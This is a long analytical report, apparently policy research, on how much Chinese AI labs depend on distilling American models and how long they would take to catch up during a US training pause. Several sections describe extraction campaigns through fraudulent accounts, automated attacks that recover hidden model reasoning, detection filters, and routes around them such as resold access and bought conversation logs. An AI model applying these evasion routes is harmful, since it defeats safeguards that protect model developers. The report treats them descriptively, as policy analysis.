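Whether Chinese laboratories could keep up their speed during an American pause depends partly on how much of that speed comes from American models. Most of the evidence concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Estimates of how much distillation helps China range from a modest benefit to about seven months of progress.

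### How distillation works

The term once had a narrower meaning. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to its possible outputs. That requires access to the inside of the teacher, as Quanta Magazine points out, so outsiders cannot do it with a closed model. They can still ask the model questions and train on what it writes. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, thinks "synthetic data" describes this better, as he explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

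A developer begins with prompts that exercise a skill the student model lacks. The developer decides which skills to copy by choosing what to ask and how often, as the US think tank CNAS (2026) notes. The teacher model answers, the developer throws out the poor answers, and the student trains to predict the rest, much as it learned to predict ordinary text in pre-training. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Reuters describes this work in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs*, published in The Straits Times.

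The student still needs reinforcement learning afterwards, in which it has to learn from its own attempts at a task. Lambert points out that another model's attempts cannot replace them. Generating these attempts uses most of the compute in this stage, but the teacher can help by grading them. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude for this.

Distillation saves compute because the leader has already done the search. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail many times before it solves a hard problem, but a follower can get the finished solution with one query. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can then reuse the answer as often as it likes. Followers can also skip more work than before. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times.

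The best public evidence on how well it works comes from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives these scores, with each model's size in active parameters (the numbers it uses to process each piece of text):

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
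|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within about ten points of R1 on every test, but the smallest fell 51 points short on competition mathematics. Part of the reason may be what researchers call the capacity gap. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 400*, summarises a study in which students eventually stopped benefiting as their teacher improved. Chips therefore matter even for copying, because a laboratory that can train only small models will gain less from a large American teacher, as Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*.

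The saving also varies enormously by subject. To reach a given score, the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary ones on GPQA, but at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Neither figure is a safe guide to general capability, so Epoch AI looked for broader evidence, but found only a little. Olmo 3, whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only 56 per cent of the time, although the smaller model does considerably worse on some tests. Epoch AI tentatively guesses from this evidence that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it.

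### The other channels

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind. A follower can draft through distillation, or by waiting for training environments to get cheaper so that it has more money for other things.

Copying a method can be quick once somebody has shown that it works. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

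But copied methods probably help the follower less than these cases suggest. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research. The leaders copy too, and Chinese companies make this easy by publishing their weights. The American start-up Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

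Stealing a model's weights would give the thief the leader's model at once. Fist and colleagues say that well-resourced states can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot currently prevent it. A pause would not remove the risk, since the finished models would still be on the companies' servers. A trend line cannot represent such a sudden jump, so a forecaster has to estimate its probability separately.

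Chinese laboratories also depend on American chips, which they buy, smuggle or rent. That dependence would continue during a pause on training unless the US government also changed its chip rules.

### How much Chinese laboratories collect

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns in the same month.

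Lambert considers DeepSeek's share negligible. For MiniMax and Moonshot, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per exchange, which comes to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's comparable dataset had 20 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about four billion. The two companies could therefore have obtained enough data to improve their models noticeably.

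Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, about 11 times the February total. Alibaba alone exchanged over 151 million in three months, according to 80,000 Hours. ChinaTalk adds that Alibaba concentrated on software engineering and other long tasks, and that Xiaomi collected its customers' coding sessions.

Anthropic is accusing its own competitors, and outsiders cannot readily check its counts. A message count also doesn't measure how much a model improved. Lambert says that most distillation uses a model to clean and refine existing data, and that a teacher's answers sometimes make the student worse for unexpected reasons. Still, other evidence supports Anthropic's accusation. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones, and some occasionally identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. According to the Council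 on Foreign Relations, the White House also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data it took illicitly from US laboratories.

Reuters studied distillation in China by reviewing more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that the practice had spread from university experiments into industry, with software to collect answers automatically and specialist staff to prepare them for training. Much of this work is meant to produce small, cheap models for purposes such as manufacturing. The review is good evidence that distillation is common, but weaker evidence that China's best models depend on it.

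### The Institute for Progress estimate

The most widely quoted estimate in months comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). As ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours report it, IFP estimates that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capability has risen with compute, that advantage alone should put China about 13 months behind. IFP then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, leaving a lag of about 6.5 months.

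A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so IFP's figures make each doubling worth 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is then like gaining two doublings, or four times the compute, and 80,000 Hours makes the same comparison with chips. In symbols, if R is the compute ratio and d is the factor by which distillation multiplies the follower's compute,

lag = 3.25 × log₂(R / d)

With R = 16, the lag is 13 months if d = 1 and 6.5 months if d = 4.

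The fourfold gain agrees with Epoch AI's "several-fold", but this is not strong confirmation, because both estimates rely on DeepSeek's R1 experiments. ChinaTalk itself calls the evidence behind IFP's calibration scarce. The R1 experiments also differ from what Chinese laboratories do now. R1's reasoning was fully visible to the models trained on it, while American companies hide much of their models' reasoning, so the fourfold estimate may be too high. But DeepSeek used far less data than MiniMax or Alibaba later collected, so the estimate may instead be too low. Mathematics problems with checkable answers are also a poor substitute for the long software tasks that Chinese laboratories now want to copy.

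The result matches the measured lag. The formula would put China almost ten months behind if distillation were worth only a doubling of compute, and just over three months behind if it were worth eight times the compute. But this check works only if the two countries differ in nothing but compute and distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that total borrowing is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because it includes copied methods and cheaper data. That is hard to reconcile with both a 13-month starting point and the two months ChinaTalk adds to the American lead. With those two months, the lead would be 8.5 months, which would leave only 4.5 for all borrowing unless American laboratories have advantages besides compute, such as better researchers, that would put an unaided China more than 13 months behind.

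An earlier IFP report, from August 2026, gives different figures. Fist and colleagues put the compute advantage at ten to one and the American lead at about eight months, and said that countering distillation could add about seven more. They attribute the seven months to "a US industry estimate", and American industry has an interest in a large number. These figures imply a lead of about 15 months without distillation, or 4.5 months for each doubling of compute. IFP's later estimate pairs a larger compute advantage with a shorter lead, so the conversion from compute to months of lead is uncertain by more than a third.

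| Source | Months behind now | Months behind without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Fist and colleagues, August 2026 | 8 | 15 |
| IFP's later estimate | 6.5 | 13 |
| Saif Khan, in the Hindustan Times | 3–6 | Almost 6–12 |
| ChinaTalk, counting all borrowing | 6–7 | 13–14 |

The table contains far fewer than four independent estimates, because ChinaTalk builds on IFP's work and Khan co-wrote IFP's August report. ChinaTalk says others have reached similar figures, though with considerable variation. Since so little evidence supports the calibration, a range of three to seven months is easier to defend than a single figure of 6.5. The lower end corresponds to a doubling of compute and the upper end to the industry figure.

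All these numbers describe how far behind China would be without distillation if the United States kept advancing, so they only suggest a range for how long catching up would take during a pause. If the American frontier stopped advancing and Chinese labs could keep learning from the models already released, they might catch up in about 6.5 months, roughly their present lag. If they lost all benefit from distillation, past and future, and their effective compute grew as fast as the leader's had, they would need about 13 months. At that growth rate, 13 months is too pessimistic, because they would keep the models and data they already have.

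### The case that distillation matters less

Lambert accepts that distillation can help a laboratory catch up much faster in a particular skill, especially one for which it has no training process of its own. But he does not think it is crucial to what Chinese laboratories achieve after pre-training, and he doubts that its effect can easily be expressed in months. His main reason is that reinforcement learning, which the follower has to do for itself, is becoming more important, and he judges from their published research that Chinese laboratories do it very well.

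Some Chinese advances did not come from copying answers. War on the Rocks (2026) attributes R1's efficiency gain mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and also considers Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents home-grown. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese laboratories with leading the world in efficiency research, such as DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, a design that makes models cheaper to run. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one of several factors, contradicting a US official who called it the main reason China had narrowed the gap.

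These examples show that Chinese laboratories can innovate, but not how far behind they would be without the outputs of American models. A company can invent a better training method and also use Claude's answers to give its model a head start. War on the Rocks agrees that distillation helps in this way.

A steady lag between Chinese and American models is weak evidence for distillation in particular. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* replies to the sceptics that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025, and argues that a repeated cycle of distilling and releasing explains this better than independent innovation does. But the lag would also be steady if the compute gap stayed about the same, which is Epoch AI's tentative explanation, or if Chinese laboratories were mostly copying published methods.

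In July, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. He said that distillation would at best let the company keep closing the gap with the leaders, and that it would be difficult to truly surpass them that way. He also acknowledged that giving it up was making ByteDance fall behind, according to the Hindustan Times. ByteDance has plenty of money and data of its own, so its falling behind suggests that distillation helps a good deal. However, it is only one company, and nobody has published how far it fell behind.

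A cut-off may hurt some companies more than others. Interconnected argues that independent Chinese laboratories distil because they lack data, while the technology giants rely on distillation much less. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the giants distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, one of those giants, of the largest distillation campaign, which weakens the argument considerably.

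Chinese laboratories' strengths also suggest that distillation matters more in some fields than others. ChinaTalk finds that these laboratories have borrowed most in agentic coding, which is also where they are closest to the United States. Kimi K3's uneven results are consistent with this. Hiding a model's reasoning protects coding skill less, because users can see the actions the model takes and a follower can run tests to see whether the code works. Distillation may be worth more than 6.5 months in coding and less elsewhere. Coding is also the skill that would most help a follower build its next model, because AI research is mostly software work.

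### The crackdown of autumn 2026

In August, American companies found that Chinese firms could see the reasoning that closed models are supposed to hide. Anthropic and OpenAI moved to stop this, and both now use automated filters to detect large-scale extraction attempts. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation, which makes failed attempts expensive.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. The test measures resistance to one kind of attack and does not show how much data Chinese laboratories have lost.

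Anthropic says early evidence shows a fall of 90 to 99 per cent in the data that distillers harvest. The September disclosure works out at about 36 million messages a month. If the reduction applies to messages, a 90 per cent cut would leave about 3.6 million a month, enough to exceed the entire February disclosure in five months. A 99 per cent cut would leave a tenth as much. Anthropic's figures cover only the harvesting it detects.

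Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the new safeguards. Intermediaries resell access to American models, and some developers buy records of other people's conversations, which filters on new requests cannot take back. ChinaTalk also cites research in which student models improved greatly when trained on reconstructed reasoning instead of the original. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill, even if they make distillation more expensive or its results worse. The defences may also cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue.

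The effect on Chinese releases is not yet clear. In November Tom's Hardware reported that Zhipu had allegedly postponed its releases and that DeepSeek was having trouble with hidden reasoning. But the Zhipu report attributed the delay to reduced access to chips, which the US government was restricting at the same time. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index also widened that month, but mostly because of a better American model. Chinese developers might also have trained the models they released that autumn on data collected before the crackdown.

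If IFP is right and the new defences hold, the Chinese lag should grow from about 6.5 months towards 13. A lag grows by at most one month per month, even if the follower makes no progress, so a widening that began in mid-October 2026 could not reach 13 months before the end of April 2027. If Chinese laboratories continued at half the American speed, it would take until November 2027. Tighter chip rules could also widen the gap over the same months, so it would be hard to say how much of the change came from the loss of distillation.

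## Matching a stopped frontier versus moving past it

The estimates of 6.5 and 13 months are for how long a Chinese laboratory might take to match American models that had stopped improving. Opponents of a pause worry at least as much about what would happen next, when China would have to advance the frontier itself. We have good reasons to expect its progress to be slower from then on.

Before parity, the follower can learn from a stronger model, and it knows that somebody has already reached the level it is aiming for. That knowledge can help through what Epoch AI's Anson Ho calls a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that the goal is worth a serious effort. This effect may be why DeepSeek builds language models. A source told AI Under Heaven that in 2022 the company was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, and that ChatGPT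 persuaded its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to bet on language models instead.

After parity, the follower has to choose between untested ideas and fund the ones that fail. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, described how this differs from catching up at a Beijing conference in January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates his remarks. He said Chinese teams can usually master a method within months once somebody has proved that it works. But nobody knows how to give a model long-term memory, or whether it can be done, and Chinese researchers still prefer safer problems. He thinks leading a new approach may be the main thing China has yet to learn.

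The change would come either before or after parity. Followers can query only released models, so if the target is a better internal model, they would run out of stronger models to learn from before they reached it. But a Chinese model that matched an American one on average would still be weaker at some things. Kimi K3 was ahead at building web pages and far behind at breaking into networks, so its developers could have kept learning from American models even after their overall scores were level.

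### Why a follower might remain a follower

Ho lists three ways for a laboratory with little compute to keep up: inventing better methods faster than rivals, copying their methods, and training on their models' outputs. Only faster invention could take it past the leader, though he adds that catching up makes overtaking easier later. He doubts that poorer laboratories will invent faster. They can afford fewer experiments, and some inventions, such as the Transformer (the network design behind modern language models), save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Richer laboratories also attract the best researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. But Ho thinks small laboratories can take more risks, because their failed training runs cost less.

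His argument concerns a race in which both sides keep moving. If the Americans stopped, a Chinese laboratory would no longer need to invent faster than they do, and any improvement of its own would eventually take it past them. The argument is therefore a reason to expect slow progress after parity, rather than none. AI Under Heaven also draws a historical comparison from Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, in which Soviet engineers had orders to copy an American microchip exactly. Miller thinks this policy condemned the USSR to second place, but the comparison has the same limitation because the American chip industry never paused.

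Zhang Yiming expressed the same worry about second place when he banned distillation at ByteDance. Pekingnology's *ByteDance's Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* gives the fullest account, summarising a Chinese report based on anonymous insiders. It traces the policy to April 2023, when ByteDance began checking how staff used OpenAI's models and barred the models' output from its training data. Researchers at Seed, its AI laboratory, argued for an exception after DeepSeek released R1, again when American laboratories began using Nvidia's Blackwell chips at scale, and again after Kimi K3. The last time, they offered to distil only open-weight models, which would have involved no fake accounts and less legal risk, but Zhang refused that too. Seed is still allowed to train new models on the outputs of ByteDance's own models. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says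 ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) notes that Zhang was speaking to Seed, and that the report of his remarks did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation.

Zhang's motives are disputed. The Information reported that ByteDance acted partly to avoid more trouble with Washington over TikTok, while Pekingnology's source says TikTok was barely a factor. The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports*, citing Chinese state-backed media, says Zhang asked for "long-termism and delayed gratification" and disparaged the pursuit of leaderboard rankings.

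Zhang's view is a judgement about strategy and doesn't measure how fast a laboratory would progress alone. ByteDance's results are more informative, but mixed. Its language models fell behind those of Moonshot, a much smaller company with less compute. Its video generator, Seedance 2.0, competed with the best in the world, although ByteDance trained it largely on the weaker Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market. If ByteDance followed the same rule for video, then at least one Chinese laboratory has reached the frontier of a field without an outside teacher.

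Liang had made a similar argument in July 2024, in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He was explaining why DeepSeek had redesigned its models when most Chinese companies were copying Meta's Llama. People often put China one or two years behind, he said, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", and unless that changed, China would always be a follower. He did not think the problem was permanent. He thought Chinese companies had enough money for original research but lacked confidence and experience in organising talented people to do it.

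### What Chinese laboratories have invented

DeepSeek's best-known invention is multi-head latent attention. A language model stores information about the text it has already processed, which takes up a lot of memory. Latent attention compresses this information to between 5 and 13 per cent of its usual size. A young DeepSeek researcher came up with the idea, and a team spent months making it work. DeepSeek also developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the group's average, so there is no need to train a second network to estimate how well an attempt should have done.

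In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told Congress about two later methods. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which Zhipu has adopted, lets a model use only selected parts of the earlier text. Moonshot combined ordinary attention with linear attention, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. The combination can handle a million tokens at once. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, claims it is six to ten times faster than ordinary attention and works better on long tasks.

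All these methods save compute or memory, which Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie sees as a weakness. According to AI Under Heaven, he says that Chinese research has optimised models without developing their underlying principles, and that China must now work on the "intelligence ceiling". In an interview translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo says that R1 took AI "from 1 to 100" and not "from 0 to 1", but he adds that going from 1 to 100 may matter more.

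Tang's distinction matters less for overtaking a stopped leader than it seems to. A more efficient training method raises a laboratory's effective compute whether the laboratory is behind the old frontier or already past it. Chinese laboratories could probably gain several points beyond parity by refining known methods and adding chips. To go much further, they might need something as new as the first reasoning models, and Ho points out that OpenAI and Google have produced most inventions of that size.

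Chinese researchers disagree about whether a Chinese company will take the lead. At the January conference, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao thought the probability was quite high, despite his worries about risk-taking. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20 per cent and called even that very optimistic. Both were assuming that US companies would keep advancing, so their estimates should be higher for a paused US frontier.

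### A formula with two speeds

The time to overtake can be written as

time to overtake = D / c + M / s

where D is the distance to the level at which the leader stopped, c is the follower's speed while catching up, M is the margin that counts as overtaking, and s is the follower's speed without a leader. If the target is an unreleased model, the points between it and the best released model should be divided by s as well.

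The Hindustan Times compares Chinese laboratories to a water-skier, who can never pass the boat, which amounts to setting s at zero. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist, who meets more wind after coming out from behind the leader but can still pedal. The cyclist is the better comparison because Chinese laboratories have produced inventions of their own.

No one has measured s directly, because China has never led on the ECI. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let the American laboratory do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. A Chinese laboratory working alone would then do research at slightly over half the American speed. Research speed is not the same as index points per month, but half is a reasonable value to try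 for s.

Suppose a follower is six points behind when the leader stops, and gains one point a month until it catches up and half a point a month afterwards. It reaches parity in six months. Building a one-point lead takes another two months, or eight in total. Building a 12-point lead takes another 24 months, or 30 in total, with four-fifths of that time coming after parity.

The
 time after parity is longer than the time before it when M / D is greater than s / c, which in this example means a required margin of more than three points. A forecast of when China will first top a ranking therefore depends little on s, but a forecast of when it would have a commanding lead needs a good estimate of s.

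### A lower speed or a late start

IFP's estimate suggests that the follower might not slow down at all when it no longer has a more advanced model to learn from. Losing a fourfold gain in compute sets the follower back once, but its compute can then keep growing and its methods improving as fast as before.

If the US frontier stopped, a Chinese laboratory would catch up and then stall. With help from a teacher model, it would reach parity after about 6.5 months, when it had only a quarter of the effective compute needed to get there alone. It would not move past the Americans until about month 13, when its own effective compute reached the required level. This is an inference from IFP's figures, and the stall would probably be shorter in practice because the laboratory would still have the model it had built.

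The next table uses the same invented follower, which starts six points behind and gains a point a month until parity. It shows the total months to overtake if the follower then keeps that pace, drops to half of it, or stalls for six months and then resumes it.

| Margin in points | Full speed | Half speed | Six-month stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 6 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
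| 12 | 18 | 30 | 24 |

A stall delays a narrow overtaking more than a lower speed does, but for margins above six points the lower speed costs more.

Borrowing probably gives the follower both a head start and extra speed. Distillation provides the head start, while copied methods arrive continually, so losing them would slow the follower down. Not all borrowing would end at parity. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, count smuggled chips and returning researchers among the things China gets from the United States, and both could keep arriving.

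The autumn crackdown on distillation might eventually show which effect is larger, but it will take more than a few months of data. If the Chinese lag widens and then settles at a new level, Chinese laboratories mostly lost a head start. If it keeps widening, their progress has slowed.

A follower can also give up some speed now to gain speed later. ByteDance is deliberately accepting a lower c in the hope that learning to do its own research will raise s. Losing access to American models could lead the whole industry to make the same trade. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* argues that closing off access would persuade authoritarian states to build the frontier without American help. China might then take longer to reach parity but less time to build a large lead.

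### What a stop would free

A long American pause might lead some Chinese researchers to leave American institutions if it stopped the most interesting work. The Hindustan Times reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. Most of the Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Ho thinks pay is part of the reason. American companies could keep paying them to work on safety or cheaper models, so few would probably leave during a pause of a few months.

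Customers could matter more, at least in theory. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours, so their revenue would roughly double if a tenth of the two American companies' revenue moved to them. However, customers who want the best model would have little reason to switch before parity, and ChinaTalk doubts that revenue lost by American laboratories would necessarily go to Chinese ones. New customers also need compute. Lin said his team already used most of its compute to meet existing commitments, which left little for research. Extra revenue would help a Chinese laboratory invent things only if it could buy more chips.

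Open publication would help more directly. A halt to training more capable models need not stop universities or companies from publishing small-scale research, and Chinese laboratories could still build on one another's work, as Zhipu did with DeepSeek's attention method. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has acquired an American model's abilities, others can distil from that developer. This would bring more laboratories up to the frontier, where any of them might find the next improvement, though it would not raise the best Chinese model's score. American laboratories could read the same papers and use the methods when they resumed training.

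A follower's speed after parity also depends on how capable the American models were when the pause began. If those models could already do much of the work of AI research, a follower that matched them would have automated researchers of its own, though fewer copies because it has fewer chips, and might then speed up. AI Under Heaven warns that if China distilled a model capable of recursive self-improvement, it would never need to copy the United States again. But researchers at Chinese laboratories told the Hindustan Times that copying might not be enough, because self-improvement may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation will not have built.

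## How compute and algorithmic progress change the estimate

To match the most capable American model at the time of a pause, a Chinese lab would need about as much effective compute as that model took to build. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the current gap in effective compute and how quickly improvements in chips and algorithms would close it.

### What the compute ratios count

Published ratios of American to Chinese compute run from 3.5 to one up to 50 to one, mainly because they count different things.

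Some sources estimate each country's share of the world's AI chips. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that puts the US share of high-end AI compute at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts their shares of advanced chips at 75 and 15 per cent in 2024, and expects them to stay about the same through 2027. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives 77 and 12 per cent, which is a ratio of 6.4 to one, although it also says that the US has roughly ten times as much compute as China.

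A country's share of AI compute is a poor guide to how much its laboratories can use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. A Chinese laboratory may, for example, rent a processor in Malaysia that belongs to a local company. The American total also includes much compute that OpenAI and Anthropic do not use. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, and frontier laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026).

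IFP's ratio of 16 to one is closer to what a forecaster needs, if ChinaTalk is right that it compares the two countries' top laboratories and includes the compute that the Chinese ones rent. 80,000 Hours treats the same ratio as a comparison of the countries as a whole. ChinaTalk's reading seems more likely, because a national ratio of 16 would be about three times the Federal Reserve's estimate. The national gap may have grown since 2025, though. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

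Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to one compares a leading American laboratory with a single Chinese one, and it depends a good deal on which Chinese laboratory the forecaster picks. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Picking ByteDance, which has far more money, would give a much smaller ratio.

The largest ratio is for production, where 80,000 Hours says the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. But China also uses American chips, which will make up about two-thirds of its AI compute by the end of 2027. The production ratio would matter most if China lost access to those chips.

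### From a ratio to a number of months

If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, and the follower has 1/R as much, then the follower is where the leader was some months ago:

lag in months = 12 × log R / log g

IFP's estimate that a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months implies that g is about 13, because 16 to the power of 12/13 is 12.9. Other evidence suggests this growth rate is reasonable. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, measured four- to fivefold annual growth in physical compute, and a common estimate of algorithmic progress is about threefold a year. Multiplying the two gives 12 to 15.

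Applying the same growth rate to the other ratios gives the following lags, before any allowance for distillation.

| Source | What it compares | US to China | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack | One leading laboratory in each country | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| AI Futures Project | Advanced chips, 2024 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Federal Reserve, cited by Just Security | High-end compute, 2025 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| RAND | Total compute capacity, 2025 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
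| Fist and colleagues | US compute advantage, August 2026 | 10 | 10.8 |
| IFP's later estimate | Top laboratories, including rented chips | 16 | 13 |

The choice of ratio therefore more than doubles the result. The result also depends on the growth rate. Fist and colleagues' August figures imply that effective compute grows only 6.3-fold a year, and at that rate a 16-fold advantage would equal a lead of 18 months.

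If the leader stops, the follower's own growth takes the place of g:

catch-up time in months = 12 × log G / log (h × a)

G is the gap in effective compute between the frozen model and the follower's best model, h is the yearly growth in the follower's chips, and a is the yearly gain from better methods.

### The size of the frozen model

The target in that formula is a single model. After a stop, the leader would use its other chips to serve customers or leave them idle, and neither would make its existing model harder to match. RAND compares compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still build one flagship product, though it pays more per unit and can try fewer alternative designs. Even American companies have used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models.

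Suppose the frozen model took 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train. An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts commonly use as a unit, might average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. Finishing the training run in that time would take about 290,000 H100s. The world has around 20 million H100 equivalents, according to You's estimate. If China has 14 per cent of them, or 2.8 million, one such run would occupy about a tenth of China's stock for 100 days.

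That makes parity look easier than it would be. Several companies share those 2.8 million chips, many of the chips are serving users, and a training run needs its chips linked at one site or a few. The laboratory would also have to run experiments first, and according to Epoch AI, experiments take up most of the compute that AI laboratories buy. Still, the example shows why a country with a fifth or even a tenth of its rival's compute could match a model that has stopped improving.

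A US pause would also weaken one argument for relying on export controls. Developers trained on two chips in 2012 and on clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025, and RAND expected the controls to hurt China more if that growth continued. During a pause, the cluster China needs to match the US frontier would stop growing. Cluster size would become a problem again only when a Chinese laboratory wanted to go well past that frontier.

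### How fast methods improve

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls every year, but estimates of how fast it falls differ by a factor of 20.

The lowest and best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each model predicted text with how much compute it took to train. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months, which is a gain of nearly three times a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out any gains in reinforcement learning.

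*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability score falls by a factor of about six each year. Because the score comes from benchmarks, it includes any gains models make after pre-training.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives by far the highest figures. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and identified, for each level on the Artificial Analysis index, the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach the median level fell by a factor of 16 each year, and an average using Scher's own weights gave a factor of 60. He describes the analysis as quick and possibly mistaken.

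The next table applies these rates to a tenfold gap in effective compute. The second column shows the result if the follower gets no more chips, the third if its stock of chips doubles every year, and the last if it loses half its chips on the first day and never replaces them.

| Yearly gain from methods | Months, fixed hardware | Months, hardware doubling yearly | Months, half the hardware lost |
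|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 | 15 | 33 |
| 6 times | 15 | 11 | 20 |
| 16 times | 10 | 8 | 13 |
| 60 times | 7 | 6 | 9 |

Chips matter less when algorithms improve faster. Losing half its chips delays the follower by almost eight months at the lowest rate of algorithmic progress, but by only two months at the highest.

Scher's figures come closer to measuring a follower's progress. He distinguishes catch-up progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, from progress at the frontier, where a developer has to get more out of the largest training runs. Catch-up progress can be faster because the first laboratory to reach a level has little reason to minimize compute, while later ones can focus on saving it and can borrow from the first.

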